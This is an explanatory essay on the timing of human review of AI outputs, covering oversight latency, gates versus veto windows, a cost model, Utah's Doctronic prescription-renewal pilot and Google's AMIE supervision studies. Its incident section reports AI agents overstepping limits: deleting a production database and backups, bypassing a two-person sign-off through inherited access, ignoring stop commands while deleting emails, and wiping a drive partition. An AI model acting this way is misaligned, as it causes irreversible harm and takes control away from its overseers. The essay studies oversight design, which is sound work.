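# When humans review what AI does: before, during or after it takes effect

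## What it means for review to be early or late

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces or does and can approve, change, stop or reverse it. Banks, hospitals, social media companies and software firms all use it, and some laws require it for risky applications. The timing varies. A loan officer may read an AI-drafted refusal before it goes to the applicant. An engineer may watch a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, and stop it when it goes wrong. An auditor may read a log of decisions an AI system made last month.

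When a person reviews actions before they take effect, every action has to wait, including the great majority that are fine. Later review avoids this delay, but bad actions do harm until somebody notices and corrects them.

*Oversight latency* is the time from an output taking effect to a human decision on it. An output may take effect long after the system generates it, so a review can be slow without being late. If a refusal letter waits three weeks for a loan officer's signature, the latency is zero or less, because the applicant has received nothing yet. If a trader looks at a share order ten seconds after it went through, the latency is ten seconds, and the review is late even though it was quick, because the money has already moved.

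### Gates and switches

Writers on the subject usually place the person "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they do not agree on what either phrase means. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace these spatial terms with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a "gate", whose contribution the process needs in order to finish. If the output goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch", who can prevent or change it but is not needed to produce it.

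The test distinguishes approval from a veto window, although both give a person the chance to act before the effect. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead if there is no veto. For Baum and Laux, the step from level 5 to level 6 turns a gate into a switch. If the reviewer is away and doesn't respond, the action waits under the approval rule but goes ahead under the veto rule, just as it would if someone had read the proposal and accepted it.

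Batch review causes the opposite mistake, in which slow review is taken for late review. Suppose a benefits office lets its system draft decisions all week, and a caseworker reviews them on Friday before any letters are sent. A decision may wait up to five days for review. Baum and Laux nonetheless class such review with real-time supervision, as "synchronous with latency", because the caseworker can still change each decision before it takes effect. If the letters had gone out on Monday, the same Friday review would be late.

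Sorted in this way, review comes in four kinds.

| Kind of review | If nobody acts | Oversight latency | What the reviewer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | The output waits, however long | Zero or less | The output itself |
| Live supervision | The system carries on | Close to zero | The rest of the action, by stopping it at once |
| Near-real-time review | The effect stands | Minutes to hours | Whatever is still reversible |
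| Retrospective review | The effect stands | Days or longer | Mostly later outputs, plus any harm still to come |

The boundaries in hours and days are conventions and matter less than the last column. Baum and Laux divide the switches into three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors operations in real time and can step in immediately, which is live supervision. In the asynchronous mode, a person periodically reads logs or audits, which they say changes the system's future behavior but not the decision under review. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, did this kind of work. They read records of chats between students and an AI system and gave structured feedback on the AI's answers, which the students had already seen.

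Late review can sometimes still change the individual case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that banks catch some frauds as they happen and others afterwards, but still in time to reverse the transaction. They say such review depends on being able to detect the failure and then reverse it, or at least repair enough of the damage, and they count latency among the critical factors.

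The *correction window* is the time after an action takes effect during which a person can still undo it or prevent most of its harm. The *recoverable share* is the fraction of a loss that someone can still undo or prevent when an error is discovered after a given delay. For a mistaken bank transfer, this share may be near one on the first day and near zero once the recipient has emptied the account. It is low from the start for a medical record posted in public, because strangers who have read it will still know what it says after it is taken down.

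One organisation may review the same system in several ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of review. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces rules and contracts. According to a legal talk in the seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), people may check every output or only a sample, and they may check routinely or only when an affected person asks.

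### Limits set in advance

In Baum and Laux's third mode, which they call anticipatory, a person decides beforehand what the system may do, and no one watches the individual decisions. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can still adjust the sensitivity or the distance that triggers it. This mode differs from ordinary design because people revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves in a particular setting. Software usually enforces the limits through what one may call an *automatic check*, which allows or blocks an action without asking a person. Manheim and Homewood cite an older example, medical infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges.

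Sometimes people can control what an AI does only by setting limits in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time for review, people can't approve each action, so they must either automate without that approval or not automate at all. Live supervision can fail for the same reason. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds.

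Advance limits have two weaknesses. Someone has to foresee what to forbid, and Manheim and Homewood hold that this becomes impossible when the context shifts or the system's scope is open-ended. The agent also has to obey the limits, and Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Gates can be just as ineffective. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes. The action went ahead without review and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours.

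### Where the time goes

The time between a bad action and its repair has five parts. *Detection* lasts until a person or monitoring software notices a sign of trouble. *Queueing* is the wait for a free reviewer. *Judgement* is the time the reviewer needs to understand the case and decide. *Carrying out the correction* means killing the process, recalling the message or reversing the payment. *Recovery* lasts until the affected people and systems are, as far as possible, back where they should be. Detection, queueing and judgement add up to the oversight latency. Harm doesn't stop when the reviewer decides, so the correction must also take effect before the window closes. In scheduled review, the case queues first, and the reviewer detects the error while judging it.

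Reliability engineers have long measured something similar as time to recovery. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) applies the measure to groups of AI agents and defines each recovery time as the sum of detection, decision and execution time. Its formal definition, however, starts the clock only after the system has detected the fault, which seems inconsistent with including detection time in the sum. The paper also recommends reporting the median alongside the mean, because occasional slow steps such as human approvals skew the distribution to the right. That is sensible statistically, but anyone interested in harm should look closely at the slowest recoveries, since they are the most likely to come too late.

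Detection is often the longest part with AI agents, because an early mistake may leave no visible trace for a while. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tracked failures of agents that operate ordinary desktop applications over long tasks. Of 619 labelled failures, 602 became explicit before the recording ended. Evidence of the failure appeared a median of 17 steps after its root cause, and in 60% of those 602 cases it first appeared at the last step. In a survey of 86 deployed systems, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. The two figures come from different systems and cannot be combined into a rate, but they suggest that a person who checks early may do so before a mistake is visible.

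Queueing and judgement are old problems in the control of machines. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, asked how many drones one operator can handle. They counted the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, while the operator gets back into the situation, and because the operator has lost track of it. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of awareness. Even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions, loss of awareness cut capacity by 36%. Hiring more reviewers shortens a queue, but it does little to help a reviewer who has lost track of the situation.

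AI agents lengthen the review queue because they produce work faster than people can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a test for agents that hand over to a person when needed. Testers would measure separately how long the person takes to acknowledge the alert and how long they take to gain competent control, and would record what the agent does in the meantime.

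Public incident records contain failures at each stage. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents involving deployed AI agents, which they define broadly enough to include chatbots. In 152, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In 60, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, a person tried to stop the system or take over and could not. In one of these, a user sent repeated stop commands from her phone while an agent emptied her inbox, and by the time she reached her computer it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Another 42 counts are for repair that failed or never came, as when an agent clearing one project's cache wiped a whole drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin. An incident can be counted in more than one category, and the counts cover only what reached the press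 and the databases, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

### Automation bias

Reviewers sometimes miss errors even when they have time to find them, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. A related problem, *approval fatigue*, is the decline in attention when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions.

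A gate that requires approval before an action takes effect guarantees that a person acted, but not that they looked at the proposal. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that when approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate. It suggests testing reviewers with planted bad proposals, which the testers block before they can do damage. This test measures the *catch rate*, the share of bad outputs that a reviewer or an automatic check detects and stops or corrects.

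Reviewers may catch a larger or smaller share of errors before an AI's action takes effect than after, and it is not obvious which share should be higher. An early reviewer can prevent all of the harm but must predict what the action will do. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can do this in real time for AI-written changes to complex software, since even its developers often do not understand what a change will do. A late reviewer may be able to see the broken result, but some errors stay hidden however long the reviewer waits. Manheim and Homewood give the example of predictive policing, where feedback can mask mistakes.

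### An illustrative cost model

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates how these quantities trade off. Its numbers are invented, except for one catch rate, which is noted where it appears.

Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong and *h* the loss from an error that nobody corrects. Let *w* be the cost of making one action wait for approval. The early reviewer catches a share *d1* of errors and prevents the whole loss from each. The late reviewer catches a share *d2* but rescues only the recoverable share *r*. Reviewing an action costs the same amount, *c*, either way. The expected cost per action is then:

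- with early review, c + w + p × h × (1 − d1)
- with late review, c + p × h × (1 − d2 × r)

The review cost cancels, and late review is cheaper when

w > p × h × (d1 − d2 × r).

The right-hand side is the extra loss that early review prevents. If waiting causes a greater loss than that, the organisation does better to let the action through and review it afterwards.

Suppose an AI makes one error in every hundred actions, each error loses $1,000, and reviewers catch 90% of errors whether they review early or late. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per action. If late review happens after an hour and can still recover 95% of the loss from each error it catches, early review is worthwhile only if the delay it causes costs less than $10 × (0.9 − 0.855), or $0.45, per action. If late review happens after a week and can recover only 20%, that threshold rises to $10 × (0.9 − 0.18), or $7.20.

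When review delays vary, the median can be misleading. Suppose nine reviews in ten happen within the hour and the tenth takes a week. The median delay is still about an hour, but the average recoverable share drops to 0.875. This raises the threshold from $0.45 to about $1.13, which makes late review about two and a half times harder to justify.

If the early reviewer is inattentive and catches only one error in seven, roughly the rate at which paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), early review prevents 14% of the expected loss. Week-late review still prevents 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, so it is better even if waiting for early review causes no loss.

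That result depends heavily on the assumption that the late reviewer is still careful. If that person also catches only one in seven, week-late review prevents about 0.03 of the loss, and early review is again the better choice unless a wait costs more than about $1.10. A bored reviewer is no more accurate after the action than before it, so someone has to measure whether catch rates really differ before choosing late review in this example.

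The comparison also assumes that some review is worth doing. In the example, review a week later saves $1.80 per action, so at $2 per review it loses money unless its findings also improve later outputs. The formula leaves out that benefit, which is the main purpose of most retrospective review.

Using a single figure for waiting is another simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a penalty for every period a task stays unfinished, with a higher weight for urgent work such as a supplier decision that holds up a purchase. It also counts interrupting a person separately from taking up that person's time. When many tasks share one reviewer, the penalty for waiting, *w*, grows with the queue, so it depends on how much else the organisation sends for approval.

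Early reviewers also block correct actions, a cost the formula omits. If a reviewer blocks 2% of correct actions and each block costs $50, early review costs another $0.99 per action, more than double the 45-cent threshold. Late reviewers make the same kind of mistake when they reverse a correct action.

Errors that build on each other have the opposite effect. The model treats every action as separate, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists ways they can be linked: an agent keeps a corrupted result and reuses it, one error causes several later ones, or restoring the system doesn't undo its effects outside the system. In such cases *h* grows while the review waits, and a recoverable share that covers only the first error is too high.

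The formula's most serious omission is the size of individual losses, because *p* × *h* is an average. One error in a hundred at $1,000 gives $10 per action, and so does one in a hundred thousand at $1 million. The formula returns the same thresholds for both, although a small firm could absorb a $1,000 loss every week and might not survive a single $1 million loss. The largest losses may also be the hardest to reverse. If so, averaging the recoverable share over all errors, most of them small, makes late review look safer than it is. A cost per action is the wrong measure for an error that nobody can reverse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls reversibility the most important single criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost".

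## Prescription renewals in Utah: moving doctors' review from before to after

Utah is testing an AI system that renews patients' existing prescriptions, and it plans to move doctors' review from before the renewals take effect to afterwards. The system belongs to a company called Doctronic, which charges $4 per renewal. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, doctors are to review renewals that have already gone out, and in the third, they are to check only a sample. Utah allows this under a program that temporarily suspends certain rules so that companies can test AI products. Officials signed the contract in October 2025, and according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) the first renewals followed in December.

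To renew a prescription, a patient proves who she is and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and the system applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If the renewal looks appropriate, the system recommends it; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

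### What the contract requires

Published accounts disagree on how many renewals doctors must check first. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) give the number as 250 in each drug class. The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), applies the first phase to the "first 250 patients processed through the system" and does not mention classes. The commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also counts patients overall.

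The contract as signed requires reviews for 250 patients before renewals take effect and then 1,000 afterwards. Its attached drug list sorts 192 medicines into nine classes, so a count by class would mean up to 2,250 reviews before and 9,000 after. The higher figure could be explained by a change to the plan, which the state's AI office can amend in writing, or by Doctronic deciding to do more than it must.

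| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | AI approval rate, doctors' agreement with the AI, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

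The contract sets no deadline for the later review in phase two. In April 2026 officials wrote, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, that it must come "soon after" the prescription goes out, but they gave no time limit either. That wording would allow a review the same afternoon, or perhaps the following week. There is also some doubt about how many cases doctors will review, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. That contradicts the contract and would make review in phase two about as limited as in phase three.

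The contract lists the measures in the table but sets no level that Doctronic must reach on them before doctors step back. The April letter adds only that the company must show "consistent safety" first.

Phase two saves doctors no work, since they still review every decision; they save time only in phase three. In the cost model above, the review cost *c* stays the same, and the only change is that patients no longer wait for a signature. A day's wait hardly matters to someone with two weeks of tablets left, though it may matter a good deal to someone who has run out of a blood thinner. The state justifies the pilot mostly by the weeks or months a new patient may wait for an appointment, and phase one already avoids that wait.

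### Which mistakes a later reviewer can still correct

Several limits in the contract make errors less dangerous or easier to repair. The system can only renew prescriptions, not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient has therefore usually taken the medicine before, at a dose a doctor chose, which makes a severe reaction to a first tablet unlikely. The system can't renew controlled drugs, which people may abuse or resell and which nobody can recover afterwards. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, so even if everyone misses an error, the prescription comes up for another decision within about three months.

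A reviewer can correct a wrong renewal most easily before the patient collects the medicine, because the pharmacy can still cancel the order. After that, someone has to reach the patient and persuade her to stop taking it, and the doses she has already taken can't be undone. A wrong refusal is easier to correct because the patient can go to a doctor, although she may miss doses in the meantime.

Late review is adequate for many of these medicines. Another week of an unneeded vitamin supplement, for example, does little harm. Late review is riskier for blood thinners. Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, said that the list includes them and that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Suppose a patient on the blood thinner apixaban has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee since her last prescription. The combination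 raises the risk of bleeding, which could begin in the first days. By the time a doctor reads the case two weeks later and stops the prescription, the patient may already have had a bleed.

Moving the review earlier would not help if the patient never mentioned the ibuprofen. The doctor judges the case on the information the AI gathered, so neither would notice anything wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who described this problem in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In a memo of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed what pharmacy records may leave out: blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, pregnancy, and notes from a recent hospital stay.

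The same memo proposed tighter limits for the riskiest drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Before each renewal of three blood-thinning drugs, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, planned operations and painkillers such as ibuprofen, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would see a doctor at around day 90. These limits, set in advance, would still protect patients after doctors stop approving each renewal. However, the office recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to give access to their full health records, and note why people decline. It argued that the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests, and with the office's own proposal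 to require a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

A patient injured before an error is corrected can still seek compensation. The contract leaves her legal remedies intact, but Doctronic's terms of service limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed that this cap not apply to renewals.

One potential advantage of late review is that the reviewer can find out what happened to the patient. A phone call a week after the renewal might reveal bruising or dizziness that no one could have seen beforehand. The contract makes little use of this. In phase two, doctors are to evaluate the same four things as in phase one: whether the renewal was appropriate, the medication history, the screening for interactions, and the questions about symptoms. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but planned reviews of clinical outcomes begin only in phase three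 and happen once a year.

### The results so far

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a lab result. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

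Doctronic prefers to cite 97% agreement, and both figures come from the same reviews. Fierce Healthcare explains that when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of the two found appropriate. This method can only raise the score, because the second doctor could turn a disagreement into an agreement but did not review cases the first had approved.

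Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between the two figures to ordinary disagreement among doctors. If that were the whole explanation, the second doctors should have objected to roughly 9% of the contested cases, the rate at which the first doctors objected to recommended renewals in general. Instead, they objected to about a third (three percentage points out of nine). Some may have deferred to a colleague's doubts, if they knew of them, but many of the first doctors' objections probably had merit.

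The larger weakness is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They were also judging recommendations the AI had already made, which risks automation bias. An agreement rate does not distinguish careful approvals from careless ones, though planting some bad recommendations would help to tell them apart. The American College of Physicians, a doctors' organisation, warned in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently.

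About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is mildly reassuring, but if a renewed drug makes a patient bleed, emergency room staff may not connect the bleeding to the renewal. More importantly, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the record covers the AI and a doctor together, whereas phase two removes the doctor's approval.

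On October 22, 2026, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published a fuller count, based on data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter at most, which is far below 72%. The two percentages may be shares of different totals, since some people presumably gave up or failed the identity check before the system reached a clinical decision, but the published data don't show whether they are. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 came from the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of them.

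Outside scrutiny came late. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, objected early on that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. By the fall, ten volunteer clinicians were checking the company's figures for the state. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators and further clinical pilots, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

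The pilot had probably not left phase one by then. Fierce Healthcare placed it there seven months in, and Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the three phases without identifying the current one. The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026, with one extension of up to a year possible, and the service was apparently still running in November. With hundreds of completed renewals, Doctronic may well have passed 250 patients. If it had and was still in phase one, either the state has treated that number as a minimum or the company is counting by drug class. 600 renewals spread over nine classes would average fewer than 70 per class.

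### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the patient, adjusts the dose and looks for side effects and new interactions. Without this reassessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

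The state refused the next day. Officials replied that doctors were approving every renewal in phase one, so the program was already "operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

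This reply is a good reason not to stop phase one. It doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three, because the plan removes the safeguard that officials relied on. In its May memo, the AI office offers a better defence by comparing the pilot with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office also cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevent even a few of those deaths, delay harms patients' health as well as inconveniencing them. But the office concedes that emergency doctors and pharmacists usually have the patient in front of them, and that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment the pilot handles. It also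 acknowledged in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### What a run of clean reviews can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. How bad could the system still be?

Let *p* be the true share of renewals with a serious error, and assume for now that doctors find every one. The chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual upper 95% bound:

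p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 250 clean reviews, the bound is about 1.2%. The true error rate might be far lower, but a rate just under 1.2% would still produce 250 clean reviews more than one time in twenty. Phase two could therefore begin with evidence that doesn't rule out about 12 serious errors in its first 1,000 renewals, all sent before a doctor reviews them. If those 1,000 were also clean, the bound for all 1,250 would fall to about 0.24%, or one in 417.

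Rarer errors would mostly go unnoticed. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in 250 reviews and a 29% chance of finding none in 1,250. It takes about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors to rule out a rate that high, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Even if none of the renewals completed through September contained a serious error, there were too few to show that the rate of serious errors was below about 0.5%.

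These bounds assume that doctors catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound after 250 clean reviews doubles to about 2.4%, and they will almost never catch an error that depends on something the patient left out. The bounds also average over all medicines, although the danger is concentrated in a few. If one renewal in 20 is for a blood thinner, 250 reviews include about 12 of them, and 12 clean reviews leave a bound of 22% for that group. If doctors instead reviewed 250 renewals in each drug class and found no serious errors, the bound for each class would be 1.2%.

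Phase three reviews too few renewals to make up the difference. At the volume through September, a monthly sample of 5–10% would be three to seven renewals. If the service grew to 1,000 renewals a month, with one serious error each month, a 10% sample would include an error about once every ten months. Even then, the patient might have finished a 30-day supply before the review.

However, no one requires 3,000 clean renewals from a family doctor, and the state may reasonably want to know only whether the AI does worse than ordinary practice. To find out, doctors could review a mixture of AI and human renewals without knowing which were which. They would have to repeat at least part of this review after any significant change to the system. Such a change may be coming. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more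 of the cases it now sends to doctors. Clean reviews of the more cautious version reveal little about those cases, because the AI did not approve them.

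## A diagnostic chatbot supervised live and supervised later

Google has tried two ways of having doctors supervise AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews patients by text and suggests what might be wrong with them. In a simulation published in 2025, AMIE only collected the patient's history, and a doctor later decided what to tell the patient. In a clinic study published in 2026, it discussed possible diagnoses with real patients while a doctor watched the chat and could stop it. Both arrangements are more cautious than the later phases of the Utah pilot, in which prescriptions will go out before a doctor reviews them.

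### Advice that waits for a doctor

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used in the simulation, g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"). It may ask a patient about anything relevant but may not give individual medical advice, which includes naming a diagnosis or recommending a drug, test, referral or other step for that patient.

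The interview has three phases. g-AMIE takes a general history until it can list some likely diagnoses, asks questions to help tell them apart, and then summarises what the patient said and invites corrections. A second AI agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can have it rewritten up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

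Google calls this "asynchronous oversight" because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the interview. The name is confusing because Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" for review that happens after the AI's output has taken effect. With g-AMIE, the review happens after the interview but before the output takes effect, since the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until a doctor has approved it.

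The wait can still hurt a patient who is seriously ill. In one scenario, a woman with stomach pain mentioned near the end of the interview that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. Telling her to go to hospital seems to count as individual advice under the study's definition, so it would have to come from the doctor. A real clinic would need a way to move such cases to the front of the queue, or an exception to the rule for emergencies. The simulation couldn't measure the harm from delay because its patients were actors.

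Some of what g-AMIE tells patients also escapes the doctor's review. Raters found that it avoided individual advice in 90% of interviews and gave possible, but not definite, advice in the rest. One borderline case was a low-risk suggestion that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. However, only one rater judged each interview, and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled earlier AMIE chats for medical advice, their agreement was 80%.

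### When expert edits make a good draft worse

For the simulation, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. British guidance expects a physician assistant to manage the conditions independently in half of these scenarios, but not in the other half. Each actor went through the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each of the two human groups had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had done the interview. Finally, 19 independent doctors rated the results.

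g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures. It asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Its top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The grader behind those accuracy figures was itself an AI, running on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE, which is a reason for some caution. But the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. They gave a favourable rating to the whole package, including the reviewer's edits and decision, in 68.3% of its cases, against 35.0% and 43.3%.

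These gaps probably exaggerate g-AMIE's advantage over clinicians in ordinary practice. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions and to discuss it with the patient, and nobody had trained them to withhold it. Stutz and Harris (2025) write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the workflow would likely underestimate clinicians' abilities significantly.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The two times come from different studies, and consulting by text is slow, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. The 40% figure also excludes time spent on follow-ups, which reviewers requested instead of sending the message in 6.7% of scenarios. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall from about 40% to about 33%.

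The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%), made them less appropriate in 13 (21.7%) and made them neither better nor worse in the other 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty, so some of the apparent damage could be chance. It is fairly clear, though, that the edits seldom helped. The same reviewers improved 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and 16.7% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

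Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this contrast may partly be regression towards the mean, since very good drafts tend to get worse when anything changes and poor ones tend to get better. Some simple arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right. Suppose a reviewer repairs a share *f* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Review then increases the number of right answers only if

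(1 − a) × f > a × s.

If 53% of the drafts are right, the reviewer must repair wrong drafts at slightly more than the rate at which she spoils right ones to break even. At 82%, roughly g-AMIE's score, her repair rate must be more than four and a half times her spoiling rate, and at 95% it must be 19 times. A reviewer who improved a mediocre system's drafts could therefore make a better system's drafts worse, even if her skill stayed the same.

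The formula counts all errors equally, so this isn't a strong argument for removing the doctor. A reviewer who makes three minor diagnoses worse but catches a missed heart attack lowers the average score and probably saves a life. In the simulation, reviewers often added urgent tests or a higher level of care. They also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE made up or got wrong, according to Vedadi and colleagues' reading of the cases. g-AMIE made such mistakes about as often as the human clinicians misremembered things, and a few of g-AMIE's mistakes mattered. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

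The raters approved of only 50% of the reviewers' final decisions on g-AMIE's cases, though this was more than for either human group. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Some of these failures may have been omissions. For the woman with stomach pain, the reviewer of g-AMIE's plan didn't add a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers, although the reviewed plans from both human clinicians included one.

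Automation bias could explain why reviewers left such gaps, but not why they changed so much. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. In interviews, seven described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. They often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. The raters may have judged the result by different standards or disagreed about the medicine. The reviewers also had no training for the task and could only send the message or request a follow-up, though some would have preferred to call the patient.

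If the edits did harm, a clinic could keep the approval step but restrict editing. It might let reviewers correct facts and add urgent steps freely but ask them for a reason before they change a diagnosis. The simulation didn't test this.

### A doctor watching every chat

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE on real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults completed a text chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Besides taking a history, this version gave patients information that took effect as soon as they read it. At the end of the chat, it presented possible diagnoses, framed as things to discuss with the doctor, and suggested next steps if the patient asked.

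A doctor watched each chat from start to finish through a video call in which the patient shared her screen. Seven doctors took turns at this, with their cameras off during the chat. They were to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress caused by the chat
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
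- a request from the patient to end it.

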